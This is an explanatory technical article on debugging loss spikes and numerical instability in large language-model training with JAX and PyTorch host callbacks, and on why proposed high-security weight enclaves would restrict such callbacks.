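# Host callbacks for debugging loss spikes and numerical instability in large training runs

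## What goes wrong in a large training run?

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. No single chip can do this in a useful time, so developers spread the work over thousands of accelerators (GPUs, TPUs and similar chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks) and keep them running in step for weeks or months. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days (cited in Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). Ordinary computers called hosts, each with a CPU and an operating system, load the training text, start programs on their accelerators and write results to disk.

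*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates one failure every 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. Most failures are easy to detect because a memory chip reports an error or a server stops responding, and automated tools then replace the machine. Failures are more troublesome when the run continues with wrong numbers. The training loss, a measure of prediction error that engineers monitor throughout, may jump above its recent level (a loss spike), climb without recovering (divergence), or become NaN ("not a number"), the value that floating-point arithmetic returns for an undefined result. On a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems caused only about one in eighteen unexpected interruptions, but finding the cause took from several hours to multiple days.

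### One training step

A run repeats the training step many thousands of times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides this step on a single GPU into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step.

In the forward pass, the accelerator runs a batch of text through the model's layers as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

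The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient, computed as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Engineers plot it next to the loss.

With many accelerators there is an extra stage. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each GPU runs the same model on a different slice of the batch, as Google's *Scale JAX training across multiple GPUs* explains, so each ends up with a different gradient. The accelerators then perform an AllReduce, an exchange that combines all the local gradients and hands the same result to everyone. If $N$ accelerators compute gradients $g_1, \dots, g_N$, each of them now holds

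$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k .$$

A model too big for one accelerator must also be split, either by layer or within layers, so the accelerators have to exchange tensors during the forward and backward passes too.

Finally, the optimizer updates the weights. The simplest rule is $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The Adam family of optimizers, which most large runs use, also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. One bad gradient therefore affects later updates through those averages. Many runs limit the damage by clipping the gradient. If its norm exceeds a ceiling, often 1.0, the program scales the whole gradient down so that its norm equals the ceiling.

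A normal step on Meta's largest cluster takes about 20 seconds. People can inspect only a small fraction of what the accelerators compute in that time.

### From Python to a computation graph

Researchers write the training step in Python, but accelerators do not run Python, so a compiler first turns the code into a computation graph, a fixed program of tensor operations. Google's *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* describes the three phases of this process in JAX, Google's framework for this kind of work. JAX first traces the Python function by running it once with placeholders instead of real data and recording every operation. The XLA compiler then turns this record into an optimized program for the device. Every later call with inputs of the same shape and number format skips the Python and runs the stored program.

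This makes debugging harder, because a Python `print` inside the function runs only once, during tracing, before there are any numbers to print. In an example from the JAX documentation, printing a variable gives only a description of a 2-by-3 array of 32-bit numbers. The accelerator computes the actual values later, and they stay there unless the graph contains an instruction to send them out. Usually the graph returns the loss and a few statistics. A host callback is an operation that sends chosen tensor values to the host and runs a Python function on them.

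### Checkpoints and rollbacks

A large training run will certainly stop many times, so teams save checkpoints to resume from. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, the optimizer's running averages and any other state the run needs, such as its place in the data, and it can fill terabytes. Saving one can stall the accelerators, so teams have tended to save every 30 minutes or every 100 steps or so. However, ByteRobust, the system Wan and colleagues built at ByteDance, saves after every step with less than 0.9% overhead.

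After an ordinary crash, the job reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps it lost. In a rollback, engineers deliberately restart from an earlier checkpoint because they distrust the training that came after it. They may then skip the batches that preceded the problem or change a setting. In its account of a 375-billion-parameter run, *K2-Horizon* (2026) treats rollbacks as a routine response to loss spikes.

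A checkpoint can be a perfect copy of weights that were already wrong. Wang (2026) points out in *SCOUT* that restarting from the newest checkpoint may bring the corruption back, while cautiously choosing an older one throws away healthy work. Choosing well requires knowing when the fault began, which may be long before anyone noticed it.

### Where NaNs come from

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which sets the range, and the rest hold the fraction, which sets the precision. Training used to run in the 32-bit format fp32. Shorter formats are faster and take less memory. Two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between the exponent and the fraction. The limits below come mainly from *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and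 Higham, 2019).

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest finite number | Smallest normal number | Largest relative rounding error | $e^x$ overflows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000006 | x ≈ 88.7 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0005 | x ≈ 11.1 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.004 | x ≈ 88.7 |

bf16 has nearly the same range as fp32 but is much less precise, while fp16 is more precise than bf16 but has a much smaller range. Low precision can cause small weight updates to be lost. The next bf16 number after 1 is 1.0078, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at exactly 1. Training programs therefore commonly mix formats and keep sums that are sensitive to rounding in fp32.

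Overflow does not stop the program. The IEEE (2019) floating-point standard requires that a result too large for the format become infinity under the usual rounding rule. Infinity is a valid value, and 1 divided by infinity is 0. But an operation with no sensible answer returns NaN, as happens with infinity minus infinity, zero times infinity, zero over zero, infinity over infinity, and the square root of a negative number. Lawlor, in *Weird Floating-Point Numbers*, explains that zero over zero has no sensible answer because $x/x$ is 1 for every nonzero $x$ while $2x/x$ is 2, and both become zero over zero when $x$ is 0.

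The softmax function shows how easily this happens. It turns a list of scores into probabilities, and language models use it both in their attention layers and to choose the next token:

$$\text{softmax}(x)_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}} .$$

When a softmax exponentiates the scores 12 and 10 directly in fp16, the first exponential is about 162,755, which exceeds the limit of 65,504, so the accelerator stores infinity. The second, about 22,026, fits. The sum is infinity, so the first probability is infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, and the second is 22,026 divided by infinity, which is 0.

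The remedy is to subtract the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, $e^{-12}$, so the true answer does not change. The scores become 0 and −2, their exponentials 1 and 0.135, and the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. No exponent is now above zero, so the exponentials cannot overflow, and their sum is at least 1, so the program never divides by zero. Without the shift, scores of −18 and −20 would produce zero over zero, because both exponentials round to 0 in fp16. Blanchard and colleagues show that the shifted formula is about as accurate as the plain one, and standard software libraries use it. The shift cannot repair an input that has already overflowed, because if the largest score is infinity, subtracting it from itself gives NaN.

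A NaN spreads because arithmetic on it gives another NaN. A single one in an input to a matrix multiplication turns a whole row or column of the output into NaNs. From there it can reach the loss, then the gradients, and then every accelerator through the AllReduce. Unless the program checks for NaNs and skips the update, one undefined operation can turn all the weights into NaNs within a step.

### Three classes of fault

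Optimization can become unstable even when the code is correct and the hardware is healthy. The gradient is a reliable guide only for small steps. If the learning rate is too high, the weights overshoot, the next gradient is larger, and the overshoot grows. Whether a run diverges also depends partly on chance. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their random seed diverged. The training text matters too. In the same study, no run diverged on a clean corpus across 20 seeds, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes some of its loss spikes to low-diversity sequences and to duplicates sorted by hash.

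Rounding also belongs in this class, since the hardware is doing what the number format prescribes. Anand and Su (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, trained nearly a thousand language models in formats of 8 bits or fewer and found that every combination of formats eventually became unstable, because small rounding biases in the gradient added up. They also tried to rescue a small test network that reliably failed around step 5,100. Switching it to fp32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only postponed it. The weights were damaged before the problem was visible in the loss, so a rollback of 20 steps would not have helped.

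Software bugs are mistakes in the training code, its configuration or the libraries underneath. Some crash the job. Others let it run but train the model incorrectly, for instance by dividing the loss by the wrong number of tokens or loading a weight incorrectly. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) checked three training frameworks with five models at Amazon and found 61 problems, 32 of which were silent, meaning that the loss kept falling. It also warns that a fault can appear far from its source, as one might expect when separate teams maintain the parts of a training job.

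Faulty hardware can also disrupt a run. *TrainSDC* (2026) defines silent data corruption (SDC) as an incorrect result from a hardware fault that triggers no error signal. Aging parts, manufacturing defects and, more rarely, radiation can all cause it. The effect of a wrong bit depends on its position. In bf16, flipping the top exponent bit of 1.0 gives infinity, and flipping that of 1.5 gives NaN, while flipping the lowest fraction bit has little effect. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately flipped bits inside the matrix multiplications of small models on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Flips during the backward pass did most of the harm, raising the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in some runs to infinity. These were stress tests, with faults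 far more frequent than in production.

### Why the loss curve cannot tell them apart

The three classes have little in common as causes, but an optimizer step that is too large, a wrongly scaled loss and a flipped bit all result in a bad update to the weights. The loss at the next step is a single number, averaged over the whole batch, that reflects how good the weights now are, and many different errors inside the model produce the same number. Altenbernd and colleagues saw small spikes that vanished at once after some injected faults, and concluded that nobody could distinguish them from normal training behavior. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, found isolated spikes in some runs, slow drift in others, and, in the most deceptive cases, a loss that settled somewhat too high. A poorly chosen learning rate can cause any of these patterns.

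A NaN doesn't identify its cause either. Wan and colleagues list bad data, code bugs and silent data corruption as possible sources. They traced four NaN incidents in one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Three came from the infrastructure and one from user code, but four cases are too few to predict the cause of the next one. The reported loss can also change when the model hasn't. When the Mellum2 team moved to another cluster and halved the number of data-parallel workers, one component of the loss dropped noticeably because the framework computed it as a running average, which now had more batches to settle over.

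Combining the gradients also hides where an error occurred. Suppose four accelerators compute 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 40 for the same weight, and the 40 is an error. The AllReduce gives all four the mean, 10.1. Nobody can tell from that mean which accelerator was wrong, or whether any was, since four correct values near 10 could produce it too. All four then make the same bad update, so their copies of the weights still agree and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. A NaN hides even more, because a single one makes the whole sum NaN on every accelerator. The separate gradients from before the AllReduce would show where the error occurred, but the accelerators soon overwrite them.

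Some of the most useful numbers never leave the chip's fast internal memory. Attention scores are the inputs to the softmax, and a sudden jump in the largest one is a good warning of trouble. But most models now compute attention with FlashAttention, a single fused program that does not store these scores. According to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026), getting the largest score requires either rewriting that program or repeating the computation, and neither is acceptable in a large run.

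Engineers who want to know why a run failed need to read values from inside it. They often need values from a single layer on one accelerator at one step, and they seldom know in advance which layer, accelerator or step that will be. But a developer who fears that a government will steal its model weights needs to keep any data from leaving the run.

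## How does a host callback get a value out of a running computation?

To see a value that the graph doesn't already return, engineers have to add a host callback to the Python code and compile again.

### Following one callback through JAX

The function below tries to print the same number in two ways. It adapts an example from the tutorial JAX's *External callbacks*.

```python
@jax.jit
def f(x):
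    y = x + 1
    print("plain:", y)
    jax.debug.print("callback: {}", y)
    return y * 2

f(2)
f(5)
```

The two calls produce three lines of output:

```
plain: JitTracer(~int32[])
callback: 3
callback: 6
```

The ordinary `print` runs only while JAX traces `f` on the first call, so it shows a placeholder's description and not a number.

During tracing, `jax.debug.print` adds an operation to the graph with `y` as its input and stores the text template, but prints nothing. The braces in the template have to stay empty until the computation runs. A Python f-string would fill them immediately, inserting the placeholder's description instead of the value of `y`.

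XLA then compiles this operation along with the others. Each time the accelerator reaches it, the runtime copies the current value of `y` to the host, where JAX passes it to a Python function as an ordinary array in CPU memory. Here the function fills in the template and prints the result. `jax.debug.print` is a thin wrapper around `jax.debug.callback`, which accepts any Python function, so an engineer could use the latter to plot the array or write it to a file. The function has the same access to disks and networks as the rest of the host process, which is the reason for the security objection.

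The transfer works differently on different chips. The source code of JAX's older `host_callback` module documents one version, built on an XLA mechanism called the outfeed. The host runs one thread per accelerator to receive values and another to call the Python functions. Received values wait in a buffer, 256 MB by default, until they are passed to their function. If the Python functions are slow, the buffer fills, the receiving threads pause, and eventually the accelerators stop because they can't send their next value. JAX's developers deprecated this module in March 2024 and replaced it with the three functions compared below.

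A debugging callback usually runs in the background while the accelerator carries on, so a value may be printed after the function that computed it has returned, and a log cut off by a crash may lack the last values computed before it. Two prints of unrelated values can also swap places, because the graph records which operations need which values but not the order of the Python statements. According to JAX's *Compiled prints and breakpoints*, engineers can force the original order with `ordered=True`, though this raises an error under transformations that run code in parallel. They can also call `jax.effects_barrier()` to wait until all pending callbacks have finished.

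`jax.debug.breakpoint()` uses host callbacks to pause a program and open a prompt where an engineer can inspect values in the function and its callers, then let the program resume. It doesn't allow stepping through the code line by line. An engineer can put the call behind a condition so that the program pauses only when a tensor contains an infinity or a NaN.

### Three kinds of callback

JAX has three callback functions because the compiler needs to know what it may do with a piece of Python that it cannot read.

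| | `jax.debug.callback` | `io_callback` | `pure_callback` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Printing, plotting, logging | Functions with side effects, such as reading a file | Functions that only compute a result from their inputs |
| Returns a value to the graph | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works under automatic differentiation | Yes | Only if its inputs don't depend on the variable being differentiated | Only if the engineer supplies a derivative rule |
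| Can the compiler drop it? | JAX doesn't guarantee that it runs | No | Yes, and it may also run it more than once |

The last row matters most for debugging. JAX assumes that a function passed to `pure_callback` has no side effects, so the compiler can delete the call if nothing uses its result. The JAX tutorial demonstrates this with a callback that prints a message and returns zero. The message appears only when the surrounding function returns that zero. An engineer who logs values this way could wrongly conclude from a missing message that the program never reached that line.

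The differentiation row follows from how JAX computes gradients, which is by chaining together a derivative rule for each operation in the graph. JAX can't derive a rule for arbitrary Python, so it can't differentiate through a callback that returns a value into the calculation unless the engineer writes the rule. `jax.debug.callback` doesn't need one because it returns nothing, so the loss cannot depend on it.

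This makes `jax.debug.callback` the natural choice for looking inside a training step, and `io_callback` the safer one if a missing record would be misleading. When JAX differentiates a function, a debug print inside it shows only the values from the forward pass. To see a gradient, the engineer passes the tensor through a function that returns its input unchanged but has a custom derivative rule, which prints the incoming gradient before passing it on. In the documentation's example, the function being differentiated computes $2x$, and the print shows a gradient of 2.0.

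Many large runs save memory by discarding activations (layer outputs) after the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. The old module's documentation shows callbacks in the recomputed part firing twice, so duplicate lines in a log don't necessarily mean that the model processed a batch twice.

### Example: printing an attention logit above 100

Suppose an engineer suspects that the attention scores, also called attention logits, are growing out of control. Printing all of them would produce an unreadable flood. This function prints one number per layer, and only if the largest logit exceeds 100:

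```python
def check_logits(logits, layer):
    largest = jnp.max(logits)
    jax.lax.cond(
        largest > 100,
        lambda m: jax.debug.print(
            "layer {n}: largest logit {m}", n=layer, m=m),
        lambda m: None,
        largest,
    )
```

The accelerator finds the maximum and compares it with 100. `jax.lax.cond` puts both branches into the graph, and the accelerator runs one of them at each step. An ordinary Python `if` would fail because `largest` is still a placeholder when Python evaluates the condition. In a normal step, the accelerator takes the empty branch and sends no value to the host. If the logits are split over several accelerators, they first exchange their local maxima, one number each.

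The condition misses NaNs. If any logit is NaN, `jnp.max` returns NaN, and NaN > 100 is false, so the function produces no message in the case where the engineer would most want one. Writing the condition as `~(largest <= 100)` catches both large values and NaNs.

Conditional callbacks can also go wrong under `vmap`, which rewrites a function for one example so that it handles a whole batch. Because examples in the batch may need different branches, JAX runs both branches and then selects the right result for each example. In the JAX tutorial, a callback meant to raise an error for negative numbers worked correctly on 0, 1, 2 and 3 one at a time, but raised the error when `vmap` processed them together. A conditional print inside such a function would also run when its condition is false. It is safer to take the maximum over the whole batch first and put the condition outside `vmap`.

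The example also assumes that `logits` exists as a tensor, which it doesn't under FlashAttention.

### Hooks in PyTorch

PyTorch, the other main framework for training large models, normally needs no callback. By default it runs the Python code line by line and launches each operation on the GPU as it gets there, so an ordinary `print` shows real values. Its hooks let an engineer inspect a layer without editing the model's code:

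```python
def report(module, inputs, output):
    print("layer 7:", output.abs().max().item())

handle = model.layers[7].register_forward_hook(report)
```

From then on, PyTorch calls `report` every time layer 7 finishes its forward pass, until the engineer calls `handle.remove()`. A forward pre-hook runs just before the layer and receives its inputs. A backward hook receives the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's inputs and outputs, and a tensor hook receives the gradient for one chosen tensor. As *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains, layer hooks work because users define a layer's calculation in `forward()` but run the layer through `__call__()`, which looks up the registered hooks and calls them around `forward()`.

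A hook receives a tensor that is still on the GPU. The value is copied to the host only when the function converts the tensor to a number, as it does above with `.item()`. Hooks can also replace a layer's inputs, so a carelessly written debugging hook can alter the training run.

Large runs often give up this convenience for speed. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, traces Python into a graph much as JAX does. When it reaches code it can't trace, it ends the current graph, runs that code in ordinary Python, and starts a new graph afterwards. The compiler can't optimize across this graph break, and until recently an ordinary `print` caused one.

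Hooks work only partly under `torch.compile`. According to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023; last updated January 2026), the compiler traces forward hooks installed before compilation. By default it doesn't detect hooks added, changed or removed later, because checking for them at every call would take time. A hook attached to a compiled model in the middle of a run may therefore produce no output. Backward hooks cause graph breaks, and Constable expects that even without the breaks they would all fire together after the compiled backward pass finished. They would still report the gradients, but too late to pause the calculation at the layer where a gradient went wrong.

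Newer tools remove much of this difficulty. PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* (2026) describes a print operation that goes into the graph without breaking it, a one-line function that logs gradient norms, and a recipe for printing the activations and gradients of every layer. The closest counterpart to `jax.debug.callback` is `@leaf_function`, which marks any Python function as opaque so the compiler calls it without tracing it. PyTorch suggests using it to write log files or hash tensors. The tools also handle tensors split across several GPUs. In the example, a tensor of eight numbers prints as two lines of four numbers, each labeled with the GPU that holds them.

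CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature, are stricter. They record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it many times, so the CPU doesn't have to launch each operation separately. NVIDIA's *Constraints* explains that the recording contains only GPU operations, and that Python code that ran during recording doesn't run again during replay. A hook that counts how often a layer runs would therefore stop counting after the recording. A hook that prints a value fails during recording, because the GPU hasn't computed anything yet. According to NVIDIA's *Capture Failures*, calling `.item()` at that stage stops the program with an error. Engineers can use `cudaLaunchHostFunc` to add a host function that runs at every replay, but that function may not call CUDA. They can also leave the value in GPU memory and read it after the replay.

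In TensorFlow, an older Google framework, `tf.print` adds a print operation to the graph, and `tf.py_function` adds an operation that calls an arbitrary Python function.

### Copying, waiting and gathering

A callback that sends one number per layer costs little, but a full tensor is another matter. Suppose a model represents each token by 8,192 numbers (an assumed but plausible width) and processes a batch of 33.5 million tokens in bf16, which takes two bytes per number. The output of a single layer then occupies

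$$33.5 \times 10^{6} \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \ \text{bytes} \approx 550\ \text{GB}$$

at every step, over the whole cluster. With 100 layers, saving just one activation per layer would produce 55 TB per step.

The 550 GB is easier to copy to the hosts than to store. If it is spread evenly over 16,384 accelerators, as many as Meta used for Llama 3, each holds about 34 MB and can copy that to its own host in a few milliseconds. But if a step takes 20 seconds, writing this one activation to storage at every step requires 27.5 GB per second of sustained bandwidth. Such a dump is practical for a few steps or a few accelerators, but not as a permanent record.

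Gathering the tensor in one place is worse still, because no single accelerator has room for 550 GB. By default, `jax.debug.print` prints a split tensor as a whole. According to JAX's reference page, this requires an all-gather, in which the accelerators assemble the complete tensor from their pieces. The old `host_callback` module also collected split tensors on one device, and its documentation warned that the device could run out of memory. The option `partitioned=True` avoids the all-gather by printing each accelerator's piece separately. This is often better for debugging anyway, since it shows which accelerator holds the odd value.

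Waiting for a value can slow a run more than copying it does. A CPU normally queues work well ahead so that the GPU stays busy. If the Python code reads a value from the GPU, the CPU stops queuing work until the GPU has computed that value. The GPU then runs out of work and sits idle until the CPU queues more. In a large job, every other accelerator has to wait for the slow one at the next AllReduce.

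These waits are easy to cause by accident. NVIDIA's *Writing Sync-Free Code* lists among the causes `.item()`, `.cpu()` and any Python `if` that depends on a GPU value, including the common test for whether a tensor contains a NaN. It recommends postponing such reads to the end of the step, combining several values into one copy, or moving the decision onto the GPU. PyTorch also allows a copy that doesn't block the CPU, but code that reads the result before the copy finishes gets incomplete data. This is especially harmful during debugging, because the engineer may investigate a strange number that the model never computed.

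In JAX, a debug callback can often run without making the accelerator wait for the host, because it returns no value to the computation. If a `pure_callback` or `io_callback` returns a value, every operation that uses that value has to wait for the host to send it.

### Bugs that vanish when someone looks

The most important drawback of a callback for diagnosis is that it can change the numbers. XLA speeds up programs by fusion, which merges several operations into one so that intermediate results never go to the accelerator's main memory. JAX's documentation gives the example of a layer that multiplies its input by the weights, adds a constant and then sets negative results to zero. XLA may fuse these operations and never store the sum as a separate tensor. Printing the sum forces the program to store it, which takes time and memory and may lead the compiler to fuse the neighboring operations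 differently. `jax.debug.breakpoint()` interferes more because it needs every value the engineer might inspect.

Changing how the compiler fuses operations can change how results are rounded. Suppose a bf16 program adds 0.003 to 1 and then subtracts 1. If the compiler fuses the two operations and keeps the intermediate sum in fp32, the result is about 0.003. If the program stores the sum in bf16 and reads it back, the sum rounds to exactly 1 and the result is 0. A print between the two operations could be enough to change the result. For this reason, the JAX documentation warns that debug statements might affect the behavior under investigation.

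Anthropic had a fault of this kind in 2025, while serving its Claude models to users rather than training them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how, on August 25, a change to the code that picks each next token exposed a hidden bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs. The model computed next-token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to fp32, the native format of the TPU's vector processors. As a result, some operations gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be dropped.

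Anthropic installed a workaround for dropped tokens in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a second fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The symptoms depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where it rolled back the change as a precaution. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to fp32, accepting a small slowdown.

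Adding a print can also make a fault disappear in a training run compiled with XLA. The print hasn't fixed the fault, but its effect is a clue to the cause, because one extra print would rarely hide the effects of a wrong learning rate or a bad batch of text. The compiler, the number formats and the timing of operations are more likely causes. The fault may also be intermittent and have been absent from the second run by chance.

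Engineers can reduce the problem by compiling the callback into the program before the run starts, behind a condition like the one in the attention example. They then observe the same program that trains the model, and they don't have to recompile it after something goes wrong. But they can do this only for values they thought of in advance.

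## Why would a developer ban callbacks to protect model weights?

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights needs only enough hardware to run it, and can use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

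In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a developer would have to build to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare.

### What the draft standard requires

The weights stay in a weight enclave, the isolated part of a data center where unencrypted weights may be processed. The enclave must fit within a single facility and is part of a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Training, inference, fine-tuning and any interpretability research that needs the weights happen inside the enclave. Other research happens in the larger network, where people and AI models can run experimental code that nobody has fully reviewed.

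Computers inside the enclave run only programs on an allowlist. The developer must test and cryptographically sign each program before it goes in. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding environments there, which would seem to rule out the prompt that `jax.debug.breakpoint()` opens.

The host is inside the enclave too, but the design assumes that an attacker may control it. The accelerator therefore controls which parts of its memory the host can read, and the host can't override this even with administrator privileges. Data arrives encrypted. Before decrypting it, the accelerator blocks the host from the memory that the computation will use. It then runs the computation and encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. Accelerators also encrypt what they send one another, and they run only signed code, including the binaries for individual operations.

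Finally, hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. The limit should make stealing the weights impractically slow even if every other defense fails and nobody notices. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, but for SL4 RAND suggests a yearly total of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. A 405-billion-parameter model like Llama 3 occupies 810 GB in bf16, so about 40 GB could leave in a year, or 1.3 kilobytes per second on average. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits very useful and nearly free, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

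### Where a callback breaks the design

A callback needs an unencrypted tensor on the host, but the draft standard lets the host receive only encrypted data. If the accelerator encrypts the tensor first, the Python function gets meaningless bytes. If the accelerator sends it unencrypted, whoever controls the host can read it, and it could be any tensor in the graph, including the weights.

An exception for callbacks also adds a lot of code to the trusted computing base, which is all the code that must work correctly to keep the weights secret. If unencrypted data never leaves the accelerators, this base consists mainly of their firmware and the signed programs they run. A callback adds the host's operating system and drivers, the Python interpreter, and every library the function imports.

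*Building Open Trusted Execution Environments* (2020) puts a standard Linux environment at about 10 million lines of code or more. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that a leading AI lab's whole codebase can contain billions of lines. Either is far more than anyone can check thoroughly. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so many other packages. It includes the December 2022 compromise of a PyTorch dependency among its examples of supply-chain attacks.

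A graph without callbacks contains only operations from a known list, which a reviewer can work through. With a callback, the reviewer also has to consider everything Python can do on that host. Removing callbacks doesn't make a graph safe by itself, though. TensorFlow's security policy treats every model as a program, so someone still has to review the graph.

Some proposals would keep the host's software from handling the weights at all. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends developing a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and perform every computation on them. It would have a minimal interface enforced by hardware and no general-purpose software layers, so it could not run an engineer's Python function. RAND proposed a similar device but left open how well it could support training.

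Today's commercial hardware is less strict. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design that denies a data center's operator access to unencrypted weights and decrypted memory, but includes a protected virtual machine on the host's CPU. A callback could presumably run inside that virtual machine without exposing anything to the operator. The developer would then have to trust Python and the virtual machine's operating system, which the SL5 design tries to avoid. Thiergart and colleagues count this dependence on the CPU among the shortcomings of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

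### Which callbacks are most dangerous?

A callback can create up to three risks:

- **Reading values out.** The host receives an unencrypted tensor, which someone who has compromised the host could copy.
- **Running arbitrary code.** The Python function can do anything that the host process can, including using its credentials.
- **Returning values into training.** If the graph uses a result from the host, someone who controls the host can change what the model learns.

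How much the last risk matters depends on what the developer is trying to prevent. RAND's report deals only with theft of the weights. The draft SL5 standard also aims to protect the model's integrity, so sabotage or a planted backdoor would count as a failure even if no data leaked.

The table orders four debugging tools from least to most dangerous. The order is inferred from how the tools work, since the security literature doesn't rank them.

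| Tool | Reads values out | Runs arbitrary code | Returns values into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-graph print with fixed, reviewed formatting code | Yes | No | No |
| `jax.debug.callback` | Yes | Yes | Not through the graph |
| `io_callback` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch hook in line-by-line (eager) mode | Yes, including the layer's weights | Yes | Yes |

An in-graph print is the safest of the four, but it still gives the host an unencrypted tensor. `jax.debug.print` doesn't automatically belong in the first row, because it is a wrapper around `jax.debug.callback`. An allowlist that permits the underlying operation permits any Python function, unless it also checks which function the program attaches. In TensorFlow, `tf.print` and `tf.py_function` are separate operations, so a developer could permit the former and refuse the latter.

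`jax.debug.callback` returns nothing to the graph, but its function runs in the host process that also loads the training data and starts each step, so malicious code there might still interfere with training in other ways. The restriction on return values helps the compiler and was not designed to contain malicious code.

`io_callback` can pass values from the host directly into a compiled program. In an example from JAX's tutorial, a function on the host generates random numbers and returns them to the program, which uses them as its output. A training run built this way would depend on the host for part of its arithmetic. `pure_callback` carries the same risk because it also returns a value.

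PyTorch hooks are a greater risk in eager mode because there is no fixed graph to review. A hook receives the layer itself, so it can read the layer's weights as well as replace values, and the program can install it in the middle of a run. Forbidding hooks would not solve the problem, because ordinary Python code still chooses each operation as the program runs. A developer who wants the accelerator to run only a program approved in advance would also have to forbid eager mode.

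### Verified kernels

Even without callbacks, a compromised host might misuse the operations it is allowed to start. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, which combine individually authorized operations to get data out. They suggest two defenses. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or the developer could restrict the workload to verified fused kernels, which are accelerator programs that each combine several operations. The developer would have to verify that no kernel leaks data, alone or in combination with the others.

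A developer can start on verified kernels without waiting for a chipmaker to redesign its hardware, but they make the software more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both defenses for training as an open question.

This proposal would restrict debugging more than a ban on callbacks alone would. To see a value that stays inside a fused kernel, such as an attention score in FlashAttention, an engineer would need a new version of the kernel that outputs it, and somebody would have to verify that version before it could run in the enclave. Checking the modified kernel alone would not be enough, because the new output might also change what the other kernels could leak in combination.

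### Is a ban necessary?

No published text appears to propose banning host callbacks by name, and Thiergart and colleagues don't mention them. RAND comes closest when it notes, in its rules for SL3, that popular debugging and interpretability software breaks those rules by giving users full access to the weights. The case for a ban is therefore inferred from the SL5 architecture, mainly from the requirement that unencrypted data never reach the host.

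Callbacks could arguably be made tolerable without a ban. The draft standard permits any code that has passed testing and been signed, and an engineer could submit a callback for review with the rest of the training program. RAND is even more permissive and, at SL3, would let authorized users run arbitrary code on the weights if total output were capped low enough to keep them from taking much away, for instance at less than 1% of the weights' size per year. It would also allow this without an output limit if the network were isolated and nobody could carry a storage device into or out of the room.

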